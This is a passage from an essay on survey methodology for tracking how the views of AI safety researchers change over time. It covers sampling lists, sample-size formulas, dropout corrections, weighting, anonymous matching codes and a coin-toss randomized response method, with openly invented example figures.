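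The organisers would need archived staff pages, author lists and the names of past fellows to build the 2020 list. Issa Rice's AI Watch, a website that tracks people in the field, could help, but it has no firm criteria for inclusion and is missing many former staff, interns and independent researchers. In May 2023, it listed 7,982 positions, 5,819 of them without an end date. Some people in those 5,819 positions were still in the job and others had left, so the site alone can't be used to identify who had left.

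Two incomplete lists can show roughly how many people both have missed. If the lists are independent,

total members = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

Suppose staff pages give 160 names and author lists give 90, with 60 names on both. The estimated total is 240, but the two lists together contain only 190 people, so about 50 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with safety jobs are also more likely to publish, which makes the overlap too large.

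A study risks undercounting researchers. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) noticed that its figures for past years kept being revised upwards, and suggested that the real number of technical researchers could be 50% to 100% higher than its current count. A change of formula explains some of those revisions.

The lists could also miss whole schools of thought. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled guests at the February 2026 summit, and one critic commented that its invitations might underrepresent several groups, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. The organisers could ask someone from each group to suggest missing names, then check those names against the rule.

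They should then invite everyone on either list, including people who have left. In a field this small, they need most of them to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) includes a letter telling prominent AI researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". That is hard to achieve. In the 2020 survey, 56% of the people invited responded, and in Bensinger's, about 38% did. One researcher who ignored an invitation to AI Impacts' survey told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and guessed that junior people were more likely to reply.

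Paying people would probably help. At the rate the LEAP panel pays its experts, a ten-minute survey would cost about $38 per person, or just under $140,000 for three rounds of 1,200 people.

### What to ask

The core of the questionnaire should be questions from earlier surveys, repeated word for word with the same answer options. These could include the 2020 survey's question about existential catastrophe, Bensinger's two questions, and the 2026 survey's questions about extinction or disempowerment and about the arrival of AGI.

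The organisers should repeat old questions even when they are flawed, and put any improved version afterwards, where it can't affect answers to the original. For example, the 2020 survey's five scenarios overlapped, and Clarke and his colleagues came to think that calling one of them "Superintelligence" was a mistake, since Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios.

The survey should also ask people when they joined, what they thought at the time, and which argument they would use first to explain AI risk to an outsider. The last question would show whether the arguments people in the field emphasize have changed while their beliefs stayed the same.

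The organisers can check people's memories against what they wrote at the time. Suppose 50 respondents left dated statements. These show that 60% of them held some view when they joined, but only 45% remember holding it, so the remembered figure is 15 points too low. The organisers could raise the figure for everyone else by 15 points, but that may not be enough, because people who wrote their views down may remember them better.

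The best time to ask future entrants about their views is when they apply for a fellowship, before any mentor has influenced them. Rejected applicants could answer again a year later as a comparison group, though they would also differ from accepted applicants in other ways. Fellowship staff must never see the answers, or applicants will write what they think will get them in.

### Rounds and fresh samples

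The study needs at least three rounds to separate lasting changes from random error, and each round should invite everyone who has joined the field since the last one. The organisers should recruit extra people at the start because some will drop out. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) uses an American internet panel that loses 7% to 8% of its members a year. At that rate, about 700 people would have to answer the first round for 600 to remain two years later.

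Inviting everyone would leave no one for a refreshment sample. The organisers could hold back a random tenth of current members until the second round and another tenth until the third. *Handling attrition in longitudinal studies* extends the usual correction for dropout to this design, with three rounds and two refreshment samples. Nobody from the 2020 list should be held back, because there are too few of them.

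Even so, fresh samples can't easily separate the effects of dropout from those of repeated questioning. Okubo (2026) notes in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* that, for a yes/no question, the range of possible effects of repeated questioning is as wide as the dropout rate unless researchers make assumptions about who drops out. If 15% drop out, the range is 15 points wide, far wider than the changes the study is meant to measure. A second fresh sample can narrow the range to a single figure, but only with further assumptions about how dropout differs between groups.

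### How many people it takes

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level. A study that meets it has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, and a 5% chance of finding a change when there was none.

Suppose 12% of stayers drop a view between two rounds and 7% adopt it, a net fall of 5 points. Let s be the share who switch in either direction (0.19) and d the net change (0.05). For McNemar's test, the number of people who must answer twice is

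n = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)]² / d²

which comes to about 600. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. The version of McNemar's test matters slightly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the "mid-p" version needs at most three more pairs than the standard one, while the "exact conditional" version has considerably less power.

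With a different sample each time, and support near 50%, each sample would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

or about 1,570 people. That is more than the estimated 1,100 full-time staff in the whole field in 2025.

Even 600 is more than the field had in 2022, when it had about 400 full-time staff. If it had been growing by 25% a year, it had about 250 in 2020. But both formulas assume that respondents are a small sample from a huge population. When a survey reaches most of a small population, there are few people left whose answers could differ from the result. If there are N stayers altogether, the number needed falls to

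n / (1 + (n − 1) / N)

| Stayers | Number who must answer twice | Share of stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Very large population | 595 | – |
| 1,100 (field of 2025, if nobody leaves) | 387 | 35% |
| 320 (field of 2022, if a fifth left) | 209 | 65% |
| 170 (field of 2020, if about a third left) | 133 | 78% |

The forward-looking part is therefore feasible, since it needs only about a third of the current field to take part. The backward-looking part would need a higher response rate than either of the earlier surveys achieved. It also has too few original answers to detect small changes. If 50 of the 75 people who answered in 2020 did so again, and we treat them as a sample from a large population, we could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more.

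The smaller numbers apply only to what people said, and even a complete census doesn't remove random error from each answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the measured net change among 320 stayers would typically be off by about 2.4 points, even if all of them answered both times. An apparent change of four points could therefore be entirely due to error.

One remedy is to ask about the same view in three different ways and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and the typical error in the net change to about 1.3 points. Errors in similar questions are rarely fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

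### What the results would look like

The table gives invented results from two rounds of the forward-looking part of the study, for the view that a sudden leap in AI is likely. The field grows from 1,200 people to 1,600 between rounds.

| Group | On the list | Answered | Support at the start | Support at the end | Dropped the view | Adopted it | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
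| Stayers | 960 | 700 | 50% | 45% | 84 (12%) | 49 (7%) | −5 |
| Entrants | 640 | 440 | 40% (recalled, on joining) | 35% | 35 (8%) | 13 (3%) | −4 |
| Leavers | 240 | 160, then 80 | 60% | 40% | 20 of 80 (25%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | −2 |
| Whole field | 1,200, then 1,600 | – | 52% | 41% | – | – | −11 |

The last column uses the identity for conversion, entry and exit. The 95% confidence interval for stayers' net change is about −8 to −2 points, ignoring the correction for a small population, so conversion is very probably real. But 133 stayers switched answers, for a net change of 35 people. A third round would show how many kept their new answer.

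When the organisers traced 80 of the leavers, support among them had fallen to 40%. This drop was much bigger than the one among stayers, and the exit term doesn't include it. Some may have left because they changed their minds, and others may have changed their minds after leaving, so the questionnaire should include a question about which came first.

### People who don't answer

The organisers have a list, so they know details such as employer, type of work and year of entry even for people who don't respond. They can use these details to sort people into groups and weight the answers. Each respondent's weight is the number of people in their group on the list divided by the number in that group who answered.

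Employees of AI companies may be especially hard to reach. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only nine experts worked at frontier AI companies, or 4% of those whose type of employer was recorded. Suppose a list has 1,000 people, 400 of whom work at AI companies. If 120 of those 400 respond and 420 of the other 600 do, and 30% of the company respondents and 50% of the others hold a view, the raw average is 46%. Weighting each company respondent as 3.33 people and each of the other respondents as 1.43 lowers it to 42%.

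Weighting has a cost, because the average now depends heavily on a few people. The precision of a weighted sample is roughly that of an unweighted one of size

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

which is about 457 here, although 540 people answered. Weighting also assumes that the company employees who answered think like those who didn't. To check this, the organisers could pick 50 silent people at random and try much harder to get an answer to one question from each of them.

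When some leavers can't be found, reporting a range is better than guessing their views. Suppose 80 of the 250 people on the 2020 list have left, and the organisers can establish the 2020 views of only 40 of them, of whom 24 (60%) held the view being studied. The other 40 could all have rejected it or all have held it, so between 30% and 80% of leavers held it. If 50% of stayers held the view in 2020, departures could have raised average support by up to 6.4 percentage points or lowered it by up to 9.6.

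That range is 16 points wide because the 40 missing people were 16% of the 2020 field. Tracing 20 of them would halve it, so a few days spent looking for former members could be more useful than hundreds of extra answers from current ones. The organisers could also publish a narrower range and state the assumption behind it. If support among the missing leavers was within 20 points of the 60% among those found, the effect of departures lies between 0 and −6.4 points.

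Medians are less sensitive to a few missing people. AI Impacts checked its 2023 results by assuming that the least worried 5% had dropped out and that another 5% had skipped one of the extinction questions. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile, which was still 5%.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Clarke and his colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and they later called this a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of their conclusions. With several groups, questions and rounds, an analyst could find some support for almost any story, so the organisers should publish their criteria before the first round. They might use these:

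| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Members changed their minds | Conversion is more than half of the total change, and most switchers keep their new answer in the third round |
| New people had different views | Entry is more than half, and entrants already differed from members when they applied |
| Dissenters left | Exit is more than half, and leavers already differed from stayers in their last survey as members |
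| The field changes its recruits | Entrants resemble members when they apply, then move away from their earlier views within a year |
| Only the emphasis changed | Probabilities hardly move, but people lead with different arguments |

The organisers should apply the "more than half" rule only when all three terms have the same sign. In the invented results, conversion accounts for 5 of the 11 points, and no single explanation accounts for more than half.

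Researchers also need a criterion for finding no change, because a result that isn't statistically significant may just come from a small sample. They could call stayers' average view stable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lay within 5 points of zero. With 700 stayers and the same amount of switching, the measured change would have to be smaller than about 1.8 points to meet that criterion.

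### Matching people without exposing them

The organisers have to link each person's answers across rounds, but people may be less frank if someone can identify them. *The Airman’s Edge Project*, a study of suicide prevention in the military, cites evidence that people underreport suicidal thoughts when their answers are identifiable. AI risk is a far less painful subject, but a researcher who doubts her employer's main argument also has reason to be careful about saying so.

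One solution is for respondents to make their own code from facts they will remember. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* used letters from the name of the first road a person had lived on and from their mother's maiden name, plus their day of birth. To allow for typing errors, it accepted codes that were 80% similar if age and gender also matched.

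*CANDIDATE*, a paper about a tool for linking records anonymously, cites a study of 745 people in which codes of this kind matched 75.2% of records correctly, left 22.1% unmatched and matched 2.7% to the wrong person. At that rate, about 800 people would have to answer twice to produce 600 correct pairs. If opinion were evenly split, the wrong matches would also add nearly two points to the share of people who seemed to have changed their minds. *The Airman’s Edge Project* mentions higher match rates, of up to 92.7%, and *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence* notes that the codes work better in smaller groups.

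Self-made codes would also prevent the organisers from knowing who had answered, so they couldn't follow up with leavers who hadn't. It would be better to put a random code in each invitation and have a survey organisation outside AI safety hold the only file that links codes to names. People who don't trust that arrangement could make their own code instead.

Linking the new answers to old surveys would also raise a confidentiality problem, because Clarke and his colleagues promised respondents that only the three of them would see the raw results. One of the three would have to do the matching, or respondents would have to agree to share their answers.

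In a small field, published tables can identify people even without names. For example, only one person may have joined a particular organisation in 2014 and left for a policy job in 2021. The organisers should combine any group of fewer than about ten respondents with another group, and check that readers can't work out one person's answer by comparing tables. If one table shows 6 supporters among 12 people and the next shows 7 among 13, and the only difference is one new colleague, the rest of the office can tell that the new colleague is a supporter. The list of people who left the field should stay private, since some may not want future employers to know they once worked on AI risk.

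### Approved answers

Confidentiality doesn't remove the pressure to say what others seem to believe. One respondent to the 2020 survey later described feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable effective altruists would probably put at 10%. This respondent gave the higher figure anyway, but others may not have. People can also be wrong about what others believe. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers misjudged their own community's timelines.

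This pressure would be a serious problem if it changed between rounds. If short timelines became fashionable, people who had privately held them for years might start to say so, and the study would count them as having changed their minds, a mistake that a third round wouldn't reveal.

A partial check is to let some respondents hide their answers behind a coin toss. Each tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any one person thinks, but the group's true support is

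2 × share saying "yes" − 1

If 70% of the people using the coin say "yes", true support is 40%. When opinion is evenly split, this method needs three times as many people as a direct question for the same precision. With 300 people using the coin and 700 answering directly, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more between private and stated views. The organisers also couldn't follow individuals with this method, so they should use it for one or two sensitive questions and have the rest of the panel answer directly.
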